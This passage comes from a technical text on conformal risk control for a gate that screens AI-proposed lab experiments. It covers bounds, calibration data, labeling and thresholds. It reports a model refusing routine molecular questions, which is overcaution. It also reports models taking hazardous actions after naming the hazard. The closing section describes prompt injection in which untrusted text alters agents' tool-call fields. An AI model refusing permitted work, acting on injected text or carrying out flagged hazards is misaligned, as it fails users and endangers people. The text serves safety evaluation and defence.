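1. Suppose the laboratory also knew the new proposal's label. It could then look at all 200 cases and find t*, the largest threshold at which the gate lets through unsafe proposals in no more than 5% of them. The value of t* depends on the 200 cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its expected loss at t* equals the average of the 200 losses, which is at most 5%.
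2. The laboratory doesn't know the label, so the rule assigns the new case a loss of 1. The loss is bounded by 1, so the true value cannot be worse. Any threshold that passes the rule would therefore also have passed with the label known, and the chosen threshold is at or below t*.
3. Lowering the threshold can never turn a loss of 0 into a loss of 1. This is monotonicity. The new proposal's loss at the chosen threshold is therefore no larger than its loss at t*, and its expected value is at most 5%.

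If no threshold passes, the gate rejects everything and the loss is zero.

The rule uses most of the tolerance. In the example, if at least ten of the 200 cases are unsafe and no scores tie, a new proposal is both unsafe and accepted with probability exactly 10/200, or 5%. For general losses, the 2022 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent and their losses don't jump together at one threshold. Here B is the largest possible loss. With α = 5%, 199 cases and B = 1, this lower bound is 4%.

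Like split conformal prediction, the method bounds the average risk over calibration sets. If the cases are independent and the scores are continuous, the true risk for one calibration set follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution. It exceeds 5% for about 46% of sets and 7% for about 10%. The 2022 paper's experiments show a similar spread. In one, the loss was the fraction of tumor pixels that an image model missed, and the target was 10% with 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

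### What the 5% is a percentage of

A gate can satisfy the rule without rejecting any proposals. If 4% of raw proposals are unsafe, accepting all of them has a risk of 4%, which already meets α = 0.05. About 72% of calibration sets of size 199 would contain nine or fewer unsafe proposals, and for these sets the rule would accept every proposal. A laboratory therefore needs to know the proposer's unfiltered rate of unsafe proposals and choose α well below it.

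Another option is to calibrate on the unsafe cases alone. If there are u of them, the rule becomes (1 + U(t)) / (u + 1) ≤ α. This bounds the probability that an unsafe proposal passes, however common such proposals are. In the example u is 40, so at α = 0.05 only one unsafe case may pass and the gate drops to 87 °C. At the same α, this version rejects everything if there are fewer than 19 unsafe cases.

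Neither version bounds the number that a laboratory manager would probably ask for, which is the share of experiments run that were unsafe. The two quantities are related by

P(unsafe, given accepted) = P(accepted and unsafe) / P(accepted)

If the gate accepts 20% of proposals and the joint probability that a proposal is accepted and unsafe is 5%, then 25% of the experiments run are unsafe. Out of 1,000 proposals, the gate stops 800, which all count as successes, and 50 of the 200 that run are unsafe. In the example, the gate at 108 °C has a joint figure of 5.0%, but 8.2% of the calibration proposals it accepts are unsafe. A proposal that the gate sends to a chemist also counts as zero loss, even if the chemist then approves it by mistake.

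The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a simple remedy for guarantees that fail among selected cases, which is to calibrate only on cases that pass the same selection rule. The laboratory must fix that rule in advance. Suppose it decides, before looking at any labels, to run only proposals that score 100 °C or less. The 88 calibration proposals that meet this condition are exchangeable with the next proposal that meets it, so split conformal prediction on those 88 alone gives a temperature limit that holds for 95% of accepted proposals. The rule may also depend on all the cases together, including the new one, if their order makes no difference. A threshold tuned on the calibration labels doesn't qualify, because the tuning doesn't use the new proposal's label.

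### A ratio that rises and falls

It would be natural to keep the rule and replace the joint loss with the unsafe share of accepted proposals. The difficulty is that a stricter gate can make this share worse. Here are six constructed proposals in order of score:

| Score | Label | Unsafe share if the gate is set here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 °C | unsafe | 1/1 = 100% |
| 65 °C | safe | 1/2 = 50% |
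| 70 °C | safe | 1/3 = 33% |
| 75 °C | safe | 1/4 = 25% |
| 80 °C | unsafe | 2/5 = 40% |
| 85 °C | safe | 2/6 = 33% |

Lowering the gate from 75 °C to 60 °C removes three safe proposals and keeps the dangerous one that the hazard model missed, so the share rises from 25% to 100%. Step 3 of the proof fails because a lower threshold no longer guarantees a smaller loss, although the laboratory still knows that its threshold is at or below t*.

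The 2022 paper proves that, without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, turn its counterexample into a formula. Imagine m thresholds that all have the same true risk p, which is above the target, and whose losses are independent of one another. A final setting rejects everything. If a bad threshold passes the rule by luck with probability q, the expected loss is

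p × (1 − (1 − q)^m)

With 199 cases, α = 0.05 and p = 0.1, q is about 0.4%. The expected loss is 3.1% with 100 thresholds and 9.8%, almost twice the target, with 1,000. With a higher p and enough thresholds, the expected loss approaches 100%. Neighboring thresholds of a real gate accept mostly the same proposals, so their losses are far from independent and any excess over the target should be smaller, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the expected loss stays within the target.

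### Repairs for non-monotone losses

The laboratory has to write the unsafe share as an average of losses over single proposals before it can apply any repair. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, does this for a classifier that may abstain, which is the same problem. For the gate, the loss is α for a rejected proposal, 0 for an accepted safe one and 1 for an accepted unsafe one. If the gate accepts at least one proposal, the average loss is at most α exactly when the unsafe share of accepted proposals is at most α. At α = 0.05, accepting an unsafe proposal instead of rejecting it raises the total loss by 0.95, and accepting a safe one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 accepted safe proposals to offset one accepted unsafe one.

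The oldest fix, which the posterior sampler in the previous section also uses, replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. It does not help here because every safe proposal has a loss of α when the gate rejects it, so after the replacement its loss is never below α. The average over the calibration set is then never below α either, and the extra loss of 1 for the new case always raises it above α.

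Angelopoulos observes that the proof uses monotonicity only to show that leaving the new case out of the calibration does no harm. If the harm is small and measurable, the laboratory can allow for it. A stability constant β bounds the expected increase in average loss over all n + 1 cases when the threshold for each case is chosen from the other n, compared with a reference rule that uses all n + 1. If the reference rule keeps the risk at or below α − β, the real rule, which uses only the n calibration cases, keeps it at or below α. For monotone losses β is zero, which gives the original theorem.

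For the gate, this analysis uses a slightly different rule, which drops the extra 1 and takes the largest threshold at which the average calibration loss is at or below α. Its stability constant is

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the score ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. K is small if the unsafe share crosses α once and keeps rising, and large if it stays near α over a long range of thresholds. With 199 cases, α = 0.05 and an average K of 2, β is 0.019.

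Angelopoulos adds β directly to α to bound the error rate among accepted cases, but this bound seems too low. The rewritten loss is an average over all proposals, including rejected ones, so an excess of β in that average becomes β / P(accepted) among the proposals that run. If a gate accepts 20% of proposals, an excess of 1.9 percentage points becomes 9.5, which raises the bound on the unsafe share from 5% to 14.5%.

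β is unknown in practice, so Angelopoulos estimates it by resampling the calibration data, but does not prove that the estimate is reliable. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% with the uncorrected method and slightly above 90% with the corrected one. Learn Then Test was considerably more conservative.

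The standard rule takes the most permissive threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones fail. The generalized conformal risk control in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops before the first failure. It therefore can't select a permissive threshold that passes by luck when a stricter one fails. The expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which any case's loss can change with the threshold, and ε bounds how far the threshold moves on average when one calibration case is replaced by another.

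The search alone doesn't guarantee a risk of at most α. Prinster and colleagues construct three loss functions for which the risk is 1.5α, because whichever one belongs to the new case, the other two lead the method to the threshold where that loss is highest. The extra term Kε covers such cases, but it makes the bound very loose for a gate. A proposal's loss can jump from 0 to 1 within one degree, so K is 1 per degree, and if replacing one case moves the threshold by half a degree on average, the bound is α + 0.5.

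The generalized method also cannot use the rewritten loss. It requires the average loss at the strictest setting to be below α by some margin, but rejecting every proposal gives an average loss of exactly α. Adding the worst-case loss for the new proposal raises the average above α, so the search fails at its first step and the gate never approves a proposal.

Aldirawi and colleagues make no assumption about stability. They restrict the search to a list of m thresholds and bound the luck involved in choosing among them. For independent cases with losses between 0 and 1, the standard rule has a risk of at most α + D, where

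D = √(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n log(2m)))

with natural logarithms. The strictest setting only needs an average loss of at most α, so the rewritten loss qualifies. For 100 thresholds, the values are:

| Calibration cases n | Excess D |
| --- | --- |
| 199 | 0.126 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

To bring the risk back to α, the laboratory would run the rule at α − D. At α = 0.05, α − D is negative with fewer than about 1,270 labeled cases. Shortening the list of thresholds hardly helps, since even ten thresholds give D = 0.10 with 199 cases. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess can be of order √(log m / n) for this rule, so a better proof would not remove it without further assumptions. The correction has the same difficulty as the generalized method, because it requires the strictest setting to have an average loss of at most α − D.

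Their experiment on detecting objects in photographs shows how hard that condition is to meet. With 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 0.33, the adjusted rule exceeded the target in about 1% of random splits, while the standard rule did so in about 48%. The 48% does not violate the standard rule's guarantee, which covers only the average over splits. The adjusted level was about 0.29, but even the strictest setting had a measured loss of about 0.32, so the condition for the exact guarantee apparently did not hold, and the adjusted rule's 1% is an empirical result rather than a guaranteed one.

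For a laboratory with a few hundred labeled proposals, none of these repairs gives a useful bound on the unsafe share of experiments run. Learn Then Test can bound it, but at 5% with δ = 0.05 it needs at least 59 accepted calibration proposals, even if all of them are safe. The laboratory can more practically keep the joint loss and choose a smaller α. To hold the unsafe share near 5% with a gate that accepts at least 20% of proposals, the joint target should be 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. In the example this puts the gate at 87 °C, where it accepts 26% of proposals, so the unsafe share is at most about 0.01 / 0.26 = 3.8% on average. The laboratory can check the acceptance rate by scoring thousands of proposals without testing any.

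### The medical question-answering test

The generalized method does suit outputs in which each request produces several items and the gate keeps some of them. Prinster and colleagues tested it on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with long answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o split them into single claims. Earlier researchers had labeled each claim true or false by checking it against a reference answer. The method removed claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss for an answer was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false, which can either rise or fall as the threshold increases.

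The average loss over 25 random splits stayed at or below every target level tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as its two competitors, and often far more. The first competitor, Learn Then Test, needs stricter thresholds for its high-probability guarantee. The second, the older repair, takes the worst case over stricter thresholds for each answer separately. Different answers have their worst cases at different thresholds, so the average of these worst cases is much higher than the worst value of the average loss, which the generalized method controls.

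In a laboratory, each request would correspond to a question and each proposal to a claim. If the proposer writes ten proposals per request, the method could bound the average fraction of unsafe ones among those the gate keeps. A request for which the gate keeps nothing would count as zero, so rejecting every proposal would give the search the safe setting it needs. But these zeros would again dilute the average. Suppose the gate keeps nothing for 80 of 100 requests and one proposal for each of the other 20, and five of those 20 proposals are unsafe. The average fraction is 5%, yet a quarter of the experiments run are unsafe. The medical test measured factual errors in text, so it doesn't show that a hazard score would rank chemical procedures well enough to keep many of them.

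### Weighting the loss by severity

So far every unsafe proposal has counted the same, but the theorem allows any loss between 0 and a known maximum B. The laboratory can assign each calibration proposal a severity and count it as the loss whenever the gate accepts the proposal. If S(t) is the total severity of the accepted proposals, the rule becomes

(B + S(t)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The loss is still monotone, because a stricter gate can only remove severity from the total.

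For example, severity could be the number of degrees by which the worst-case temperature exceeds the 120 °C limit, divided by 100 and capped at 1. With 199 cases and α = 0.05, the total severity may be at most 9. The choice of α now needs more care because it is measured in units of severity, and a tolerance of 0.05 that seemed strict for a yes-or-no loss can be very lax. If the 40 unsafe proposals in the example exceed the limit by 20 degrees on average and none reaches the cap, their total severity is 8, and the rule accepts all 199 proposals.

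An average also treats many small harms as equal to a few large ones. Nine proposals that exceed the limit by 100 degrees or more add the same total loss as 90 that exceed it by 10. In the tumor experiment, a 10% average loss could mean that the model misses the edge of every tumor or that it misses one tumor in ten completely. Because the loss is capped, a mixture that exceeds the limit by 400 degrees also counts the same as one that exceeds it by 100.

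This kind of loss is least suited to rare catastrophes. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 would burst the vessel, with a severity of 1. Such proposals add only 0.001 to the average loss, far below the limit of 0.05, so the guarantee permits them. About 82% of calibration sets of size 199 would contain no such proposal and so give the laboratory no sign of the hazard.

Giving a burst vessel more weight does not solve this. If a burst vessel counts as 1,000 minor incidents, then B is 1,000 minor incidents, and B / (n + 1) is 5 with 199 cases. Even if no calibration proposal caused any harm, the smallest tolerance the rule could meet would be five minor incidents per proposal, equivalent to one burst vessel per 200 proposals. A tolerance of 0.05 minor incidents per proposal would require at least 19,999 cases.

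A clearer approach gives the catastrophic hazard its own yes-or-no loss and tolerance, calibrates a threshold for each loss, and uses the lower threshold. Both bounds then hold, because lowering a threshold never increases either loss. At a tolerance of 0.001, the catastrophic threshold requires at least 999 labeled proposals, with none of the accepted ones catastrophic. With fewer than 999 labeled proposals, the rule rejects everything.

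## Building and labeling the calibration set

The examples so far began with a finished list of 199 proposals, each with a score and a label, but a laboratory has to make its own list. Conformal risk control assumes that every label is correct and that every case is exchangeable with the next proposal, so mistakes in collecting or labeling the cases directly affect the threshold.

### What one case records

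A case should hold enough detail for someone else to draw another proposal by the same process and to check the label:

- the request, word for word, with any attached files
- the exact model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings
- the tools the model could use and what they returned
- the full text of the proposal
- the hazard score and the version of the hazard model that computed it
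- the label, the rule and measurement behind it, and the person or program that applied the rule
- how the laboratory chose this proposal for labeling

Most of these items help the laboratory judge whether a later proposal comes from the same process. Attached files alone changed what the Liverpool model proposed, and a new model version calls for recalibration. The interface can also change a model's behavior. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on the same eleven laboratory and household tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the instruction was to put away samples, but one sample was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for reagents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the hazardous action in 2% of chat episodes and 80% of simulator episodes. The three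 closed-weight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. If a laboratory collects its calibration proposals in a chat window and then connects the model to a robot, those proposals may therefore not represent what the model proposes in use.

It also helps to store the measured worst-case temperature, not just "safe" or "unsafe". If the laboratory later lowers its limit from 120 °C to 110 °C, it can then relabel every case without new tests. The laboratory should keep every proposal it drew, including malformed ones, because they all count toward n.

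### Ten proposals from one prompt

Ten proposals for the same request are not ten independent cases, because the model may give similar answers each time. Suppose a laboratory wants α = 0.01, which requires at least 99 cases, and draws nine proposals for each of 11 requests. In the worst case, the model answers a given request the same way every time. The laboratory then has only 11 distinct cases, but the rule uses n = 99 and sets the gate just below the lowest unsafe score. If 20% of requests get an unsafe proposal, the chance that the next request produces an unsafe proposal that passes is about 7.8%, nearly eight times the 1% limit.

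Proposals for the same request vary, so together they usually carry more information than a single proposal, though less than the same number of independent ones. The effective sample size is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of proposals, m is the number per request, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of two proposals for the same request. With 20 requests, ten proposals per request and ρ = 0.5, the 200 proposals carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

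*SayDo* shows how much clustering by task can widen a confidence interval in real data. Each model ran each task ten times in chat and ten times in a simulator, with the objects in fixed positions, so the ten episodes in each setting differed only in the model's sampling. Across all six models, the rate of hazardous actions was 33 percentage points higher in the simulator than in chat. Alt treats the task as the independent unit and reports a 95% interval of 22 to 43 points. Treating the 1,300 episodes as independent would give roughly 28 to 38. The true interval may be wider still, because two of the eleven tasks are versions of one scenario and may not be independent.

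The simplest remedy is to keep one proposal per request, chosen at random. Alternatively, the laboratory can label all ten and define the request's loss as the fraction of them that are both unsafe and accepted. This loss is at most 1 and never rises as the gate becomes stricter, so the rule applies with n equal to the number of requests. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, face the same problem with agents that fill in several similar fields in one episode. They suggest keeping one field per episode, or counting the episode as a failure if any of those fields fails. (For agents that take many steps, the whole run can be the case.)

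### Tuning the score on the calibration set

Labels take a lot of work to produce, so a laboratory will want to use the same ones to improve its hazard model and then to calibrate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the simplest version of this as an exercise, in which someone picks whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration set, then uses the same set to compute q. The coverage guarantee no longer holds, because the model was chosen for its performance on the calibration cases and not on the new case, so the new shortfall is no longer equally likely to take any rank.

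The effect grows with more candidates. In a constructed example, a laboratory has ten equally good hazard models whose errors on any given proposal are unrelated. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.05, q is the largest shortfall. The true temperature exceeds the reported limit 5% of the time if the laboratory chooses one model in advance, but 14% of the time if it calibrates all ten and keeps the one with the smallest q. Real hazard models tend to make similar errors, which would reduce this increase.

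Less obvious choices do the same harm, such as rewording a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the calibration labels, or dropping an "outlier" after noticing that it raised q. The laboratory can avoid this by making such choices on separate data. With 300 labels, it could use about 100 for tuning and keep 199 untouched for calibration.

### Where the labels come from

For runaway reactions, the best labels come from calorimetry. A scanning calorimeter heats a few milligrams of a mixture and records the temperature at which it starts to release heat. A reaction calorimeter runs the reaction on a small scale and measures how much heat it releases and how quickly. Process-safety criteria turn these measurements into a label. The criterion in the running example is a worst-case temperature above 120 °C. A common industrial alternative compares the worst-case temperature with the one at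 which the mixture, left uncooled, would take 24 hours to reach its maximum decomposition rate. Calorimetry takes time and equipment, and it doesn't cover toxic products or the hazards of pouring the residue into the wrong waste container.

Compatibility rules can supply some of the "unsafe" labels. A table that lists bleach and acid as incompatible is easy to apply and produces the same label every time. But it contains only the pairs someone thought to include, and it usually omits amounts, concentration and rate of addition, so a proposal that breaks no rule may still be unsafe.

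Expert reviewers can consider the whole procedure and grade how hazardous it is, which a severity-weighted loss requires. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines four tiers based on US workplace-safety rules and the international system of chemical hazard symbols. A robot may carry out a harmless task by itself, must check itself on a low-risk one, must stop and alert a person if the hazard is moderate, and must refuse if the violation is serious. But experts are slow, and other judgments can sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, acknowledges that its labeling form displayed a model's verdict, which pulls human labelers toward it. A laboratory should hide both the model's verdict and the hazard score from its reviewers.

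Language-model judges are by far the cheapest source of labels. In *SayDo*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the answers in the settings without a simulator. Alt then labeled a random 50 without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 48. In both disagreements the judge had been too strict. All 33 answers to hazardous tasks that the judge rated safe were also safe by the human label, but zero misses in 33 cases is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 8.7% among such answers. The judge's rubric also specified the hazard, which made its task easier than judging new proposals, where the judge has to identify the hazard first.

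A laboratory can combine a model judge with human labelers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and hands the case to a person if it remains uncertain. Calibration on human labels limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, with confidence 1 − δ.

### How well models judge laboratory hazards

The best-known test, *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The 19 models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are well out of date. GPT-4o scored 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, with 67.85%. It led partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini did better. The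 average score was 70% for the most common hazards but only 53% for improper operation, which is probably the category closest to a badly designed procedure. Models did worse in chemistry than in biology or physics.

*LABSHIELD*, from March 2026, tested newer models on 164 tasks with camera images from a laboratory robot. Here are some of its results, in percent:

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Right tier for dangerous tasks | Tier too low |
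| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 | 32.9 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 45.7 |

Sun and colleagues report an average drop of 32% from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The last column matters most for calibration because it shows how often a judge underrates a danger. Not every such error would let a proposal through, since a judge that rates a serious violation as a moderate hazard still flags it.

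A correct verdict can rest on invented evidence. In an example from *PolyReal* (2026), a benchmark on polymer laboratories, o3 correctly flagged solvents stored on an open bench, but it based its claim of a fire risk partly on a heating mantle that wasn't there. Anyone checking a judge's labels should therefore also check its reasons.

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested 13 models, including the mid-2026 models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on unpublished results from their company's own laboratory. The models had to predict which of 640 reactions had worked. A simple statistical model trained on the company's data beat all of them in every reaction class but one, where Opus 5 did better. No model chose between two catalysts significantly better than chance. The benchmark measures yield and not danger, but predicting how violently a new mixture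 will react probably takes similar knowledge.

In the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 refused between 38 and 75 of 800 routine questions about molecular properties, depending on how long it reasoned. If a judge refuses, the case has no label. Giving a substance's registry number instead of its structure raised refusals for drugs banned in sport by about 15 percentage points on average. A judge's hazard labels could also vary with notation, so a laboratory should write every substance in one notation.

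*SayDo* (November 2026) has the newest results. Four of its six laboratory tasks come from *LabSafety Bench* scenarios, but it measures what models do rather than how well they answer questions. Over all eleven tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the hazardous action in at most 10% of episodes in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 11% to 31%. Across the six models, 73% of the unsafe episodes came after the model had pointed out the hazard. A warning in a proposal is therefore no evidence that the proposal avoids the danger.

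None of these benchmarks compares a model's predicted heat for an unfamiliar reaction with calorimetry. A laboratory that wants to use a judge for thermal hazards has to measure the judge's miss rate itself.

### What missed hazards do to the bound

Suppose labelers miss 30% of the unsafe proposals that the gate accepts and never call a safe one unsafe. They record only 70% of the real failures, so a measured risk of 5% means a true risk of

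0.05 / 0.7 ≈ 7.1%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general correction, which comes from medical testing. Applied to the accepted proposals, it is

true unsafe share = (measured share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the chance that labelers recognize an unsafe proposal and q₀ the chance that they recognize a safe one. In the running example, labelers found 9 of the 110 accepted proposals unsafe, or 8.2%. With q₁ = 0.7 and q₀ = 1, the true share is 11.7%. If the labelers also condemn 2% of safe proposals, q₀ is 0.98 and the estimate falls to 9.1%.

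The laboratory can allow for known misses by calibrating at a lower tolerance. To hold the true risk at 5% with a 30% miss rate, it would set the tolerance to 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. At most six unsafe proposals among the 199 in the calibration set may then pass, and the gate drops from 108 °C to 101 °C. This works only if the miss rate is the same at every score.

Labeling errors probably aren't independent of the score. A hazardous proposal gets a low score when the hazard model overlooks something, and a labeler may overlook the same thing, especially if one language model supplies both the score and the label. Missed hazards would then be concentrated among the accepted proposals. If labelers miss 60% of the hazardous proposals in that group, a measured risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 12.5%. If they miss every hazard that the score misses, the measured risk is zero whatever the true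 risk is. Labels should therefore come from a different source than the score, which gives calorimetry a clear advantage.

The miss rate is itself an estimate. To find it, specialists have to recheck proposals that the labelers called safe, since rechecking only the alarms can't reveal misses. Suppose the specialists find 20 truly unsafe proposals, six of which the labelers had missed. The estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so a measured risk of 5% could correspond to a true risk anywhere from 5.7% to 10.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. In the study of recommendations, one of the two rates rested on only three labels for one catalog, and three of that catalog's four corrected rates were below zero.

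Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) found in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that noisy labels usually make conformal prediction more cautious, which seems to contradict all this. They calibrated an image classifier on the labels of single annotators, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on 5% of the images. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target.

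Random errors would help the gate in the same way. If labelers flip 5% of labels at random, then among the 110 accepted proposals they will, on average, mislabel about five of the 101 safe ones as unsafe and about half of one unsafe proposal as safe. The number labeled unsafe rises from 9 to nearly 14, and the gate tightens. But people who label hazards mostly make a different kind of error, mistaking something rare and dangerous for something ordinary. Einbinder and colleagues also simulated this by relabeling the rarest class as the most frequent one, and coverage fell. This is another reason to label doubtful proposals unsafe, which can only make the gate stricter.

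### Proposals that nobody tests

If a laboratory uses its ordinary experiments as calibration data, it has no labels for the proposals it rejected. Suppose the old gate used the same score and the laboratory tested every proposal that scored at or below 100 °C. It can then count the unsafe accepted proposals at any threshold up to 100 °C, because rejected proposals have zero loss whatever their label. The laboratory can therefore use these data to tighten the gate, but not to loosen it.

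Missing labels below the threshold are more serious. Suppose the gate at 108 °C accepts 110 of 199 proposals, but chemists refused to run 30 of those 110 because they looked dangerous. Of the 80 that ran, three were unsafe. If a robot will later run everything the gate accepts, all 110 count, and between 3 and 33 of them are unsafe. The left side of the rule is then between 2% and 17%. More data of the same kind will not narrow this range, because the chemists will keep refusing the same sort of proposal.

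*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves this for the average loss among the worst cases, and shows how to narrow the range by assuming that the odds of a bad outcome among hidden cases differ from the odds among similar observed ones by at most a factor Γ. In the example, 3.75% of the tested proposals were unsafe. With Γ = 5, at most 16% of the 30 hidden proposals would be unsafe. That is about five, for a total of at most about eight including the tested ones. But we can't tell from the data whether Γ is 5 or 50, and chemists refuse some proposals because they look dangerous, which is a reason to expect a large value.

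The laboratory can do better by testing some of the hidden cases, and calorimetry on a small sample is enough to label each one. Suppose it randomly tests each refused proposal with probability 1/5 and counts each unsafe one it finds as five. The weighted count is correct on average, and the theorem still applies with a maximum loss of B = 5. The rule becomes (5 + S) / 200 ≤ 0.05, where S is the weighted count, so S may be at most 5. The three known unsafe proposals give S = 3, which is within the limit, but one more from the random tests would raise S to 8, and the gate would have to be lowered. This method works only if every refused proposal has some chance of being tested. If chemists veto even small-scale tests of peroxides, for example, weighting can't account for that class, and the gate should reject it outright.

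Testing at random is inefficient if the aim is only to learn how large the risk is. In Mansouri's experiments on loan repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the ambiguity, while choosing the most informative ones removed a median of 61%. An outcome is informative if it is uncertain and would change the loss. For the gate, the informative outcomes are those of refused proposals with scores below the threshold.

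### How many cases

The smallest useful calibration set depends on the guarantee. Conformal risk control and split conformal prediction both need at least 1/α − 1 cases. Learn Then Test, with no failures among n cases, needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 cases. A single failure raises the minimum to 473.

| Tolerance α | Conformal risk control, no failures | Learn Then Test, no failures | Learn Then Test, one failure |
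| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The Learn Then Test columns use δ = 0.05. A failure is an unsafe proposal that the gate accepts. A laboratory that tests four mixtures a day would need 75 working days for 299 cases and almost three years for 2,995.

A calibration set that meets the minimum size may still be too small. The previous section gave the Beta(10, 190) distribution for the true risk with 199 cases and α = 0.05. This distribution requires independent cases, continuous scores, and enough unsafe proposals for the tenth-lowest unsafe score to set the gate. Under these conditions, one calibration set in 20 gives a gate with a true risk above 7.8%. With 1,999 cases, that figure falls to 5.8%. The standard deviation of the true risk is √(α(1 − α) / (n + 2)), or 1.5 percentage points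 for 199 cases and 0.5 for 1,999, so ten times as many labels reduce the spread by about two thirds.

### A threshold for each hazard class

A single gate can meet its limit overall while exceeding it on one kind of chemistry. The laboratory can instead divide proposals into classes, such as reactions that release gas or that involve peroxides, and calibrate each class on its own cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds within each class. The laboratory must be able to assign the class from the proposal alone, before anyone knows the outcome, so it can use "contains a peroxide" but not "turned out to decompose".

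Each class needs the full minimum number of cases. To be 95% confident about all classes at once, the laboratory also has to divide δ among them. With five classes, each gets δ = 0.01. At α = 0.05, that requires 90 cases per class without a failure, or 450 in total, compared with 59 for a single gate. At α = 0.01, it requires 459 per class, or 2,295 in total. If peroxides appear in 2% of requests, the laboratory would have to collect about 4,500 requests to find 90 of them. It can instead gather extra peroxide requests, as long as they resemble the ones it will meet later, because exchangeability only has to hold within the class.

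Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for a hierarchy of groups, using three small open models on multiple-choice science questions. When the mix of question types changed, the single threshold exceeded the risk limit in up to 47% of trials. With at least 30 calibration questions in each group, the group thresholds never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for two of the models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, one of the two answered none.

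If a question fails the threshold for its own group, the method applies the threshold of the broader group above it, which would be dangerous in a laboratory. A peroxide reaction that fails the peroxide threshold could pass under the general one. Salem and colleagues calibrate the broader threshold on the leftover questions, so its guarantee covers those questions as a whole but not the peroxides among them. A laboratory should send a proposal to a chemist if it fails its own group's threshold or belongs to a class with too few cases to calibrate.

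### Thresholds for the fields of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* divides the output itself into fields. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text that an agent reads on a web page may reasonably influence the body but should never change the recipient. Rahman and colleagues sort fields into roles, such as target (where an action goes), credential, command and content. A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intention. The score measures how much more the field resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. Each role gets its own threshold from the usual conformal risk control rule, with n and U counting only the fields in that role.

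A limit of α on the average violation rate over all fields allows a rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of those fields. Target fields were about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on the average would allow violations in up to about 8% of them. In one test, a single gate with a 10% limit had an overall violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With separate thresholds and a 1% limit, violations in target fields stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%. Stopping every call with a flagged field cut task completion from 35.1% without any defense to 9.9%. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones instead raised it to 25.2%. These are estimates, because the agents could not react to a blocked call.

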